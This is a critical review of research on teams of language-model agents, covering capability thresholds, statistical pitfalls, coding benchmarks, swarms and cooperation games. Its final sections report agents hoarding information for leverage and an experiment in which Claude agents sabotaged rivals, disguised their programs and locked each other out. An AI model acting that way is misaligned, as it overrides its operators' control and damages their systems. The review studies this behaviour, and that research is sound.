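Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which converts to a success rate of roughly 45%.

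This threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it.

The second number is uncertain too. Its p-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong if none existed. This is 0.004 if all 260 results are independent, but they come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

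Two related patterns did hold up after the same correction. First, the single agent's success rate predicts how well a system does. The relationship is positive, meaning that teams and single agents alike do better on tasks where a single agent does well. Kim and colleagues take this as confirmation of the threshold, but it does not show that teams lose their advantage on those tasks. Second, arrangements that amplify errors lose more when the single agent is strong, which fits their interpretation better.

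The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The researchers checked it on 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark, using the software-bug and command-line tasks, and it gave the right direction in 15. The clear exception was GPT-5 fixing bugs, where the single agent solved 65% of tasks and the best team solved 70%.

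This check is weaker than it looks because each pairing used only 20 tasks, so typical margins of error were about 20 points either way. The final regression had also already used results from both benchmarks. The researchers compared the single agent with the best of four teams, which favours teams because the highest of four noisy scores is likely to be too high by chance.

### A slope that appears by construction

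Comparing a team's gain with the single-agent score used to calculate it has another problem. Suppose four models each have a true success rate of 50%, both alone and in a team. In a short test, luck moves every score up or down by 10 points.

| Model | Measured alone | Measured in a team | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| B | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| C | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| D | 60% | 60% | 0 |

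A model that was unlucky when tested alone will probably do better the next time it is tested, whether in a team or not, and a lucky one will probably do worse. This can make teams appear to help weak models and harm strong ones. The two models that scored 40% alone scored 10 points higher on average in teams, and the two that scored 60% scored 10 points lower. A line through these changes, plotted against solo score, has a slope of −1 and crosses zero at 50%, which is the apparent threshold above which teams do harm.

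Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove the general result. If β is the true slope, and λ is the share of the variation in measured single-agent scores that reflects real differences, the measured slope tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ).

In the table, λ is 0 because all the variation is luck. If two of the models had a true success rate of 30% and two had a true success rate of 70%, with the same amount of luck, λ would be 0.8. The measured slope would then be −0.2, even though the true slope would still be zero. Longer tests reduce this bias but don't remove it.

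Kim and colleagues' regression predicts success rather than gain, so this formula does not apply directly to it. But their check of 16 pairings compares each gain with its own baseline. Yang and Shi simulated a check of that size and found that the rule would get 60% of pairings right on average even if gains did not depend on capability. The rule scored 15 out of 16 in only 1% of simulated runs without a real effect and 4% of runs with one.

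If researchers measure capability and the gain from teamwork on different tasks, luck in the single-agent scores can't create a false relationship between the two, though it can still hide a real one. For example, they can compare a model's gain from teamwork in airline bookings with its single-agent scores in retail and telecoms.

### Agents serving customers

Yang and Shi used this method to test the 45% rule on customer service. They ran about 7,950 simulated conversations in which another model played the customer of an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company. The single agent handled everything. In the team, one agent planned and spoke to the customer, another used the company's database, and a third advised on policy. All the agents in a team were copies of the same model, and the six models tested were small or inexpensive.

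Each team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in its longer conversations, based on the 75th percentile of the single agent's use. Even so, teams succeeded 28 percentage points less often on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44 points. Thirteen pairings of a model with a company passed the main technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and about the same in one.

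The 45% rule predicted the right direction in 10 of the 12 pairings that were clearly on one side of the threshold. But all 10 were above 45%, where always predicting that the single agent would win would have worked as well. In the two pairings below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team will help, the teams lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, one of these teams matched the single agent by using 5.5 times as many tokens, while the other still lost by 10 points.

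Yang and Shi could not tell whether the loss grows with capability, because results varied too much across their 12 pairings. Their estimated slope was −0.41, meaning an extra loss of about four points for every ten-point rise in single-agent success. But the confidence interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, which includes a steep decline, no relationship and a moderate rise.

About three quarters of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Teams also failed to make a necessary change to the database more than twice as often as single agents did. Teams did not make detectably fewer wrongful changes, although this was the hoped-for benefit of having specialists.

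This team had a serious flaw. The planning agent could not see the exact list of database commands, so only 25% of its orders to change something went through exactly as written, well below the 90% minimum set in advance. Showing the planner the commands raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix.

In a useful control, one agent went through the team's cycle of planning and review by itself, with the same token limit. On one of the telecoms pairings, it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. The team therefore did worse there because it divided the work, or because dividing the work hid the commands from the planner, and not because of the planning and review. A better-designed team might do much better.

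### When agents have something to tell each other

If every agent receives the same information, their messages can't add any. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this for an ideal reader, who could work out from the shared material anything the messages might reveal about the answer. Real models are not ideal readers and may do better after a discussion, but only because discussing lets them use more computation. They may gain as much by answering again or thinking for longer.

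Communication can add information when agents know different things. Suppose three agents each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and must say whether the sum is odd. An agent that knows only two of the digits has a 50% chance of being right, so the agents need to share all three to be sure of the answer. Teams can also gain if an outside tool checks their work, or if they combine models that tend to make different mistakes. A gain from using the tool counts as an advantage of teamwork only if the single agent has the same tool.

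Agents with different information benefit from working as a team only if they share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a hidden-profile task, a design that Anthropic has also used. In this task, the facts every agent has point to the wrong answer, and the facts that point to the right one are split among the agents. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five copies with the facts split among them were right only 18.2% of the time after a debate, worse than guessing among the four options. The five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases.

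That debate still beat a vote among agents who had the same scattered facts but did not talk. The vote was right 1% of the time, at nearly the same cost. But the debating agents were right even more often, 24.8% of the time, when the researchers replaced the agents' messages to each other with messages about other questions. The advantage over voting may therefore not have come from sharing facts.

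### Larger groups

A larger group of agents can hold more information, but it also has more to reconcile. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied this at Harvard and the research arm of the technology company NTT by showing each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and asking the group to name the country. In groups of GPT-4o agents that exchanged messages in pairs, average accuracy was highest with 16 agents. The groups tested ranged from 4 to 128 agents, according to Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, NTT's own account of the work.

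When they failed, small groups more often agreed on the wrong country, while large groups tended to split between the right country and a plausible rival. In one run with the French flag, the group of 4 agents lacked decisive evidence, the group of 16 correctly agreed on France, and the group of 64 split between France and Peru. Parts of the two flags look alike, so each side could find members whose evidence seemed to support it.

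A newer model did not consistently help. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate working alone from the same pieces. Groups of GPT-4o did better when agents talked in pairs, and groups of GPT-5.4 did better when every agent saw all the reports. Mixed groups did best of all in the second arrangement, probably because the two models made different kinds of mistakes. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying these results to deployed groups of agents. The best group size will certainly vary. In Kim and colleagues' web-browsing tests, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best with fewer.

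### Smaller gains are not more failures

Even if the 45% rule is right, stronger agents do not necessarily coordinate worse. Suppose a better model raises a single agent's success rate from 30% to 70% and a team's from 50% to 70%. The team has lost its advantage, but it fails less often than before. Kim and colleagues found that average success rose with model capability in all five arrangements.

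The threshold depends on the task as well as the model. Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models with the same score on a general capability index on web browsing. Working alone, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 36% and Gemini 3 Flash 34%, while each model's best team reached 48% to 50%. As models improve, people will give them harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fall below any threshold and a team may be useful.

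These experiments support the weak form of the capability claim, since teams with a shared goal often waste computation, withhold facts or talk each other into errors. They don't establish the strong form, because none shows that such failures become more common as models improve. They also can't test how agents with conflicting goals behave, because all the agents work towards the same result. If a manufacturer's two purchasing agents interfere with each other, it can replace them with one, but it can't replace its supplier's agent.

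## Experiments in which agents share one goal

A team's score doesn't show whether it did badly because its members couldn't do their part or because they wouldn't. Yadav and colleagues designed an experiment to tell these two problems apart, and OpenAI's o3 did worse in it than the weaker o3-mini.

### Ten agents with nothing to lose by sharing

Ten copies of a model play colleagues at a company for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information between them, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks, as many times as it likes. It keeps a copy of any piece it sends.

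The best policy is for each agent to ask for whatever it lacks from the agents that have it, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it can. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in all. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, which the researchers took as the ceiling.

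An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so sending another agent a piece of information earns it nothing. Withholding the information doesn't benefit it either, so this is not a social dilemma. The agent's only reason to help is the instruction to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

The table shows the percentage of the ceiling that each model's groups reached. The first column gives results for the basic experiment. The next two give results when software took over either the requests or the replies, and the last three give results with changes meant to help.

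| Model | Basic | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
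| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

Yadav and colleagues compared the first column with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was 0.16 (p = 0.71), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that capability does not predict cooperation.

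Eight models are too few to show that. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.6 to +0.8, so the data are consistent with anything from a fairly strong downward trend to a strong upward one. Popularity in chat is also only a rough measure of how well a model plans and uses tools. A more capable model can cooperate much less than a weaker one from the same developer, as o3 did compared with o3-mini, but this comparison can't show whether such reversals are common.

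### Unwilling or unable

When software makes all the requests, the agents still decide whether to answer them, so Yadav and colleagues attribute any remaining shortfall to unwillingness to share. They attribute a shortfall to inability when software answers the requests instead.

Having software make or answer the agents' requests works well for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 30% to 86% when software made the requests, but did not improve when software answered them. Its agents gave help when asked but were bad at asking for it. o3 showed the reverse pattern.

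The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. Perfect requests should help a group, or at worst make no difference, yet o3-mini fell from 50% to 17%. Its agents answered 95% of requests in the basic experiment, so a general unwillingness to share does not seem to explain the drop.

Part of the explanation is that, with automated requests, o3-mini's agents submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they held all four pieces, down from 95% in the basic experiment. An agent gains by submitting a finished task whether it is selfish or generous, so this drop can't be a refusal to cooperate. The share of requests they answered also fell, to 77%.

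The agents exchanged roughly 820 messages per run instead of 450, so they may have neglected their own tasks while dealing with other agents' requests. Or they may have lost track of their tasks because they no longer planned the requests themselves. The published measurements can't distinguish between these explanations. But the agents' private notes contain little sign of hoarding. Only about 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained explicit talk of withholding or leverage, even though its groups in that sample finished just 27 tasks per run. GPT-5 mini also submitted fewer of its finished tasks when software made the requests, so its low score in that column doesn't measure willingness alone either.

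The case against o3 is stronger. About 39% of its private notes contained such language, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the company had no market and nothing to bargain for. But o3 had problems besides unwillingness. In the basic experiment, its agents submitted only 45% of the tasks they were ready to submit, compared with 100% when software handled the replies. Automating the replies guarantees that an agent gets its information, but it also means the agent no longer has to answer anyone else, so some of o3's jump to 95% may come from having less to do.

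### Protocols, bonuses and visibility

The explicit protocol spelled out the best policy in three steps: request what you need, send what others request, and submit at once. The sharing bonus paid an agent $1,000, a tenth of the value of a finished task, for each piece it sent, so even a selfish agent had a reason to help.

If the diagnosis is right, unwilling agents should gain more from the bonus, and confused ones more from the protocol. The bonus did work better for o3, nearly tripling its output. But GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had classed as unwilling, gained more from the protocol. The protocol also tells agents to share, so it may address both problems. The bonus, in turn, seems to have changed more than the willingness of o3's agents to send information. With it, they answered only slightly more requests (69% instead of 60%), but the share of finished tasks they submitted rose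 from 45% to 77%.

The limited-visibility test hid the board showing how much each agent had earned, in case the agents were treating it as a competitive ranking. It also removed public notices and the agents' memory of their own earlier notes, so the effect can't be attributed to the earnings board alone. Several weaker groups improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount that chance could explain.

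Doubling the group to 20 agents had less effect than reported. Yadav and colleagues report that efficiency collapsed, for instance from 95% to 47% for o3-mini, but the two figures measure different quantities. The ten-agent figures are the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while the 20-agent figures all equal the number of tasks completed divided by 400, roughly the maximum for a group that size. As a share of the maximum for each group size, o3-mini's completed tasks fell from 50% to 47% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 79% to 73%. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, falling by more than half.

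### Two programmers who can't see each other's code

In the office experiment, one agent's work never interferes with another's, but in software, two changes that each work alone may fail together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 652 coding tasks built around this problem, using 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two small features to the same program. Either one agent adds both, or two agents add one each.

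The two agents work on separate copies of the code. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's changes. At the end, software merges the two copies and tests both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. The researchers wrote a joint solution to prove that the features are compatible. But in 77% of tasks the separate reference solutions conflict, so the agents usually have to agree on who will change what.

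| Model | One agent succeeds | Two agents succeed | Performance kept, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% | 68% |

Every model did worse as a pair than alone. A shortage of computation is unlikely to be the reason, since each agent could take up to 100 actions, which gave a pair twice the allowance of a single agent. The losses in the last column show no clear link with coding ability. MiniMax-M2, in the middle of the range, lost the most, and the model weakest at coding lost the least, perhaps because its score alone was already low.

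A single agent has a built-in advantage because it knows both features and sees all of its own changes. The experiment measures what happens when agents split closely connected work and can't see each other's code. Khatua and colleagues contrast the agents with human teams, but they did not test people under the same conditions.

Messages gave the agents limited help. The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on them and avoided some conflicts as a result. With ordinary merging, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 20% of the time when they could send messages and 14% when they couldn't. After software resolved the remaining trivial conflicts, they succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messages.

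In one failed pair, each agent had to add an option to the same function, which sorts items into groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. They never confirmed the default setting of one of the options, and the combined code failed. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had merge conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for those that didn't. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do.

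Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a cause:

- **Expectation, 42%:** one agent had clearly explained its work, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment, 32%:** an agent did not do what it had promised, or made a promise its partner could not check.
- **Communication, 26%:** the agents failed to exchange what they needed to know, for example because one ignored a direct question.

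These shares correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs. With so few runs, each percentage could be off by about 13 points, and the order of the causes might change in a larger sample. Still, nearly three quarters of the failures happened even though the agents had announced a plan or made a promise, which suggests that more messages would not have been enough to prevent them.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is expected because each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if each feature independently had an 83% chance of working, success would fall only from 69% with two agents to 57% with three and 47% with four.

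### The same tasks with newer models

CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, later repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and added a third arrangement. In this arrangement, a lead agent combines its own work with that of a second agent, and the two share a task list and a folder for notes.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, checked the benchmark and found 183 of the 652 pairs unfair or ambiguous. In one case, the instructions specified two file formats, but the hidden tests also required a third. The researchers rescored GPT-5.5 on the remaining 469 pairs.

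| Arrangement (GPT-5.5) | All pairs | After removing faulty pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 66% |
| Two equal agents | 51% | 59% |
| Lead and second agent | 62% | 74% |

Du and colleagues were testing their own system, which compares better with its rivals once the faulty pairs are removed. But GPT-5.5's three arrangements rank in the same order in both columns, so that ranking does not depend on their audit.

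Splitting the work between agents with equal roles lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and by only about 5 for GPT-5.5 on the full set, and the 5-point drop is small enough to be chance. The newer model may not be the only reason for the smaller drop, because the GPT-5.5 agents could also fetch each other's code from a shared repository and ran in different software. The software alone matters a good deal. On a subset of 50 tasks, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents succeeded 50% of the time in one agent program and 42% in another, although single agents did about equally well in both.

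Not every newer model has closed the gap. Du and colleagues compared published results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 valid tasks. One agent solved 26 of them, while two equal agents solved 13, a drop as large as any among the leading models in the original experiment. Two agents running on the same model solved 28 in Du and colleagues' own system, which enforces rules for working together. The agents could evidently do the work in pairs, but did not organise themselves well enough without help.

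Access to each other's code also introduced a new kind of failure. In 32% of GPT-5.5's equal pairs, both agents submitted identical code. CooperBench attributes this to agents copying each other's changes until both had the same feature and the other feature was lost.

The lead agent avoids this by producing a single combined version, typically spending another two minutes on it after its partner has finished. The team's success is an exception to the 45% threshold proposed by Kim and colleagues, since GPT-5.5 already solved 56% of the tasks alone. The shared tools seem to matter more than instructions on how to use them. On the 50-task subset, the team solved 31 tasks with the full arrangement, 15 of 46 without the shared notes, and 35 of 50 without the written protocol. The team may have won partly by using more computation, but this can't be checked because CooperBench recorded no token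 counts.

Agents can also avoid the problem by working in turn. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a small follow-up with GPT-5.5, the second agent started from the first one's finished code. Across 28 pairs of features, this never broke anything that a single agent had got right, compared with 7 such losses when agents worked at the same time and merged afterwards. However, taking turns gives up the speed of parallel work, and on the 14 most closely connected pairs it solved no more than a single agent did. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact figures are less reliable than the contrast between 0 and 7.

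### Swarms of Claude

Two agents can at least keep track of one another. Anthropic has tested much larger groups, in which this is harder.

In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's reports, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. When they ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a particular part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

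The swarm therefore used about a third as many tokens per flaw. But the independent agents were restricted to the core code, and about half of the swarm's findings lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods to be about equally efficient. The swarm's advantage may have come mainly from its freedom to search where flaws were plentiful. Its agents did make some use of that freedom as a group, building their own tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both would find more than either alone.

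A swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws. This result reflects the two models' skill at finding flaws more than their teamwork, because an agent that misses a flaw does not disrupt the other agents' searches.

Building a game is a harder test because the parts have to fit together. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to make a text-based fantasy game, and counted how many pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) ended up in the finished version. It also measured how much agents worked on files that other agents had mostly written.

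In this experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its work. The older models' merge rates fell steeply as the groups grew. In the 80-agent runs, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them.

Du and colleagues describe the same bottleneck in a team of eight coding agents. The team accepted 168 individual changes as good work but merged only two pull requests into the shared product.

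Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to divide work that divides easily, but it doesn't work when a change in one file requires a change in another. Merging everything doesn't guarantee quality either. All of Anthropic's swarms produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference. The lead agent in the GPT-5.5 experiment did help, but it had the concrete job of combining two pieces of code, and it had shared tools for doing so.

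Agents that think alike can also waste a large group's effort. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together, with each making something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies coordination with a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and are told only whether their total was too high or too low. If ten agents always guess the same number, their total is always a multiple of ten, so the agents have to settle into different roles to reach a target such as 53.

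In Riedl's guessing game, groups of GPT-4.1 agents often succeeded, but each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Giving the agents different personalities made their guesses differ in stable ways. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement each other. This shows that a short instruction can change how copies of one model divide a task, though the game was not designed to show that a group beats a single agent.

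### Knowing whom to believe

Teammates also have to judge whether to trust what they hear. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent a series of 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, that depended on facts it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on different but overlapping parts of the situation. One of them lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. It could find the liar only by noticing that one scout's reports contradicted the others'.

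Newer models did better at this in all the scenarios tested. In the route-planning version, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models dropped to about 62%. Because the scouts followed a script, the test isolates one skill, but it leaves out how a real teammate might respond, such as by correcting an honest mistake.

The hidden-profile test requires almost the opposite skill. In Anthropic's version, four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four know are misleading, so an agent that knows something the others don't has to mention it, and the others have to take it seriously even when it contradicts an apparent consensus.

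Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Yet a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, whichever model it ran on. These figures come from 400 trials per model, so chance can't explain the gap.

Anthropic says that performance on this test rises with intelligence, but the rise doesn't look gradual. Mythos 5 scored far above the other models, which were close together at the bottom. It isn't clear from the scores what Mythos 5 does differently. Its agents may volunteer more of their private facts, or they may pay more attention when other agents share theirs. Automating one side of the discussion, as Yadav and colleagues did with requests and replies, would help to separate these two explanations.

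Anthropic warns that simply making agents more trusting or more sceptical would improve one of these skills and harm the other. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so it can't just be more trusting or more sceptical than the rest. It seems to be better at judging which reports to believe.

### Which parts of teamwork improve

The clearest progress is in reasoning skills that an agent could also use alone, such as spotting a contradiction between two reports or fitting a change into existing code. Newer Claude models do both better. Strong models may also cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning by teams of simulated robots, average success fell from 49% with two agents to 43% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady, while the small model InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 17% to 8%.

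Agents have also become better at pooling scattered facts, but the evidence comes from a single model. Agents lose different amounts when they split connected work, with no obvious pattern across models. GPT-5.5 lost little, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost half. The tools the agents shared affected the loss as much as the choice of model did.

Willingness to help is the least predictable of all. The models in Yadav and colleagues' experiment ranged from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose agents sometimes sent information before anyone asked, to o3, whose agents treated it as something to trade. All eight models date from 2025, so their ranking may be a poor guide to current models. But nothing in the experiment suggests that better reasoning would have made o3's agents share more freely. They reasoned at length about bargaining when the best choice was to give the information away.

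## Experiments in which agents' goals conflict

The o3 agents in Yadav and colleagues' office experiment hoarded information even though they gained nothing by it. In the experiments below, an agent can gain by holding back, cheating or overpowering the others, so they are the most direct test of whether conflict gets worse as agents improve. Conflicts could become more frequent, do more damage, unfold faster or involve more complicated tactics, and any one of these could change without the others.

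### Paying into a common pot

A public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a larger group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play one for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and all members received equal shares, whatever they had put in. With all seven agents in one group, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it gives. Each agent therefore does better by giving nothing, although every token given is worth 1.6 to the group.

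In each round, the agents also chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Members of the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. Agents would finish the round with 52 tokens each if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and with 40 each if everyone contributed nothing.

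The researchers ran these models in early 2025, so the results are for older systems. The human figures come from a 2006 experiment that the researchers used as their template.

| Player | Tokens contributed | Payoff per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
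| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |
| Humans | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |

o1-mini and o3-mini are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o are not. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are worse at cooperating, and o1-mini fits that description well. Its contributions fell to nothing over the 15 rounds, and one of its agents explained that giving zero would maximise its own payoff.

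The results for o3-mini are more complicated. With more reasoning effort, its agents contributed more but earned less, and at high effort they ended up worse off than if nobody had contributed at all. The reason is punishment. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four, one belonging to the punisher and three belonging to the target. The average payoff is therefore

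40 + 0.6c − 4x,

where c is the average contribution and x is the number of punishments each agent hands out per round. Putting in the figures from the table gives about 0.5 punishments per agent at low effort, 1.3 at medium and 2.6 at high. A researcher who counted contributions would say that more reasoning had helped these agents, and one who counted payoffs would say that it had harmed them.

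The high-effort figures come from a single run, while the low and medium figures are averages over five runs. Agents at low effort chose the sanctioning group less than half the time, and agents at medium effort always chose it, so some of the extra punishment may reflect how many agents were able to punish.

### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a larger gap in a simpler game, again with models that are now old. Four players each decided once whether to pay into a pot that would double. GPT-4o paid in 96 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 paid in 20.

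These two models differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason for longer by splitting the decision into steps. It contributed 96% of the time without the steps and 33% of the time with 15 steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The procedure may have changed the model's goal as well as how long it reasoned.

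The size of the effect also varied between developers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time, while its reasoning version contributed in only 2 of 100 trials. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials when answering directly and 93 when reasoning at length. This was the smallest drop, and of these comparisons it came closest to testing one model with and without reasoning.

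Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by relying on their contributions. The GPT-4o agents gradually contributed less, and in groups with two agents of each model, cooperation ended below 50%.

Newer models don't show the same decline. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models without built-in reasoning to three newer ones with it, over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The older models cooperated 43% to 57% of the time, and the newer ones 52% to 57%. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a scripted partner that played generously, but 18% of the time with one that played an exploitative strategy.

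In a control game called the harmony game, cooperating earns a player the most whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player should always cooperate. The newer models always did, but the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time. A model that doesn't cooperate even when cooperating would earn it more has probably misunderstood the game, so its cooperation rate in a real dilemma is a poor measure of how willing it is to cooperate.

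De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models differ from the older ones in size and training as well as reasoning. They also asked the newer models to explain every choice, which they didn't do in the main runs with the older ones. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that current reasoning models can cooperate than that reasoning made them cooperate.

In Affonso's survey, the direction of change depended on the developer. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. All of these models faced the same opponents, so easier opponents can't explain the difference. Both companies' models became more capable over those generations, so capability alone can't explain the opposite trends.

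Models with similar overall cooperation rates can also behave very differently in the last round, when no later rounds depend on their choice. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. De Melo and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round against a generous partner, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. In the same study, Gemini 3 cooperated to the end if it was told that its partner had a cooperative reputation. An agent's behaviour over many rounds therefore does not guarantee what it will do in the last one, and a single line about its partner may change what it does.

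### Three agents and one program

Anthropic built a setting in which agents could do whatever the computers allowed, rather than only cooperate or defect as in a laboratory game. It told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Only one language could win, and the agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model, each lasting up to four hours. It had already seen similar behaviour in real use.

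The agents quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though each was following its own instructions. All the models then turned to sabotage. They shut down one another's programs, disguised their own, and sometimes locked the other agents out. The situation resembles Fearon's first-strike problem, since an agent that locks out its rivals first can finish its task, while one that waits may lose the ability to respond.

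Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a settlement. The rest were unresolved when time ran out.

Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, removed their hostile code, apologised, and asked a person to decide. If the final outcome is what matters, this experiment is evidence against the strong form of the capability claim.

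But episodes are classified by their final outcome, so some with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 count as truces even though one agent first won by force, then undid the lockout and made a truce. A company running that program would have lost control of part of its system in the meantime. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner, and it doesn't regard its Mythos models as strictly better at resolving such conflicts.

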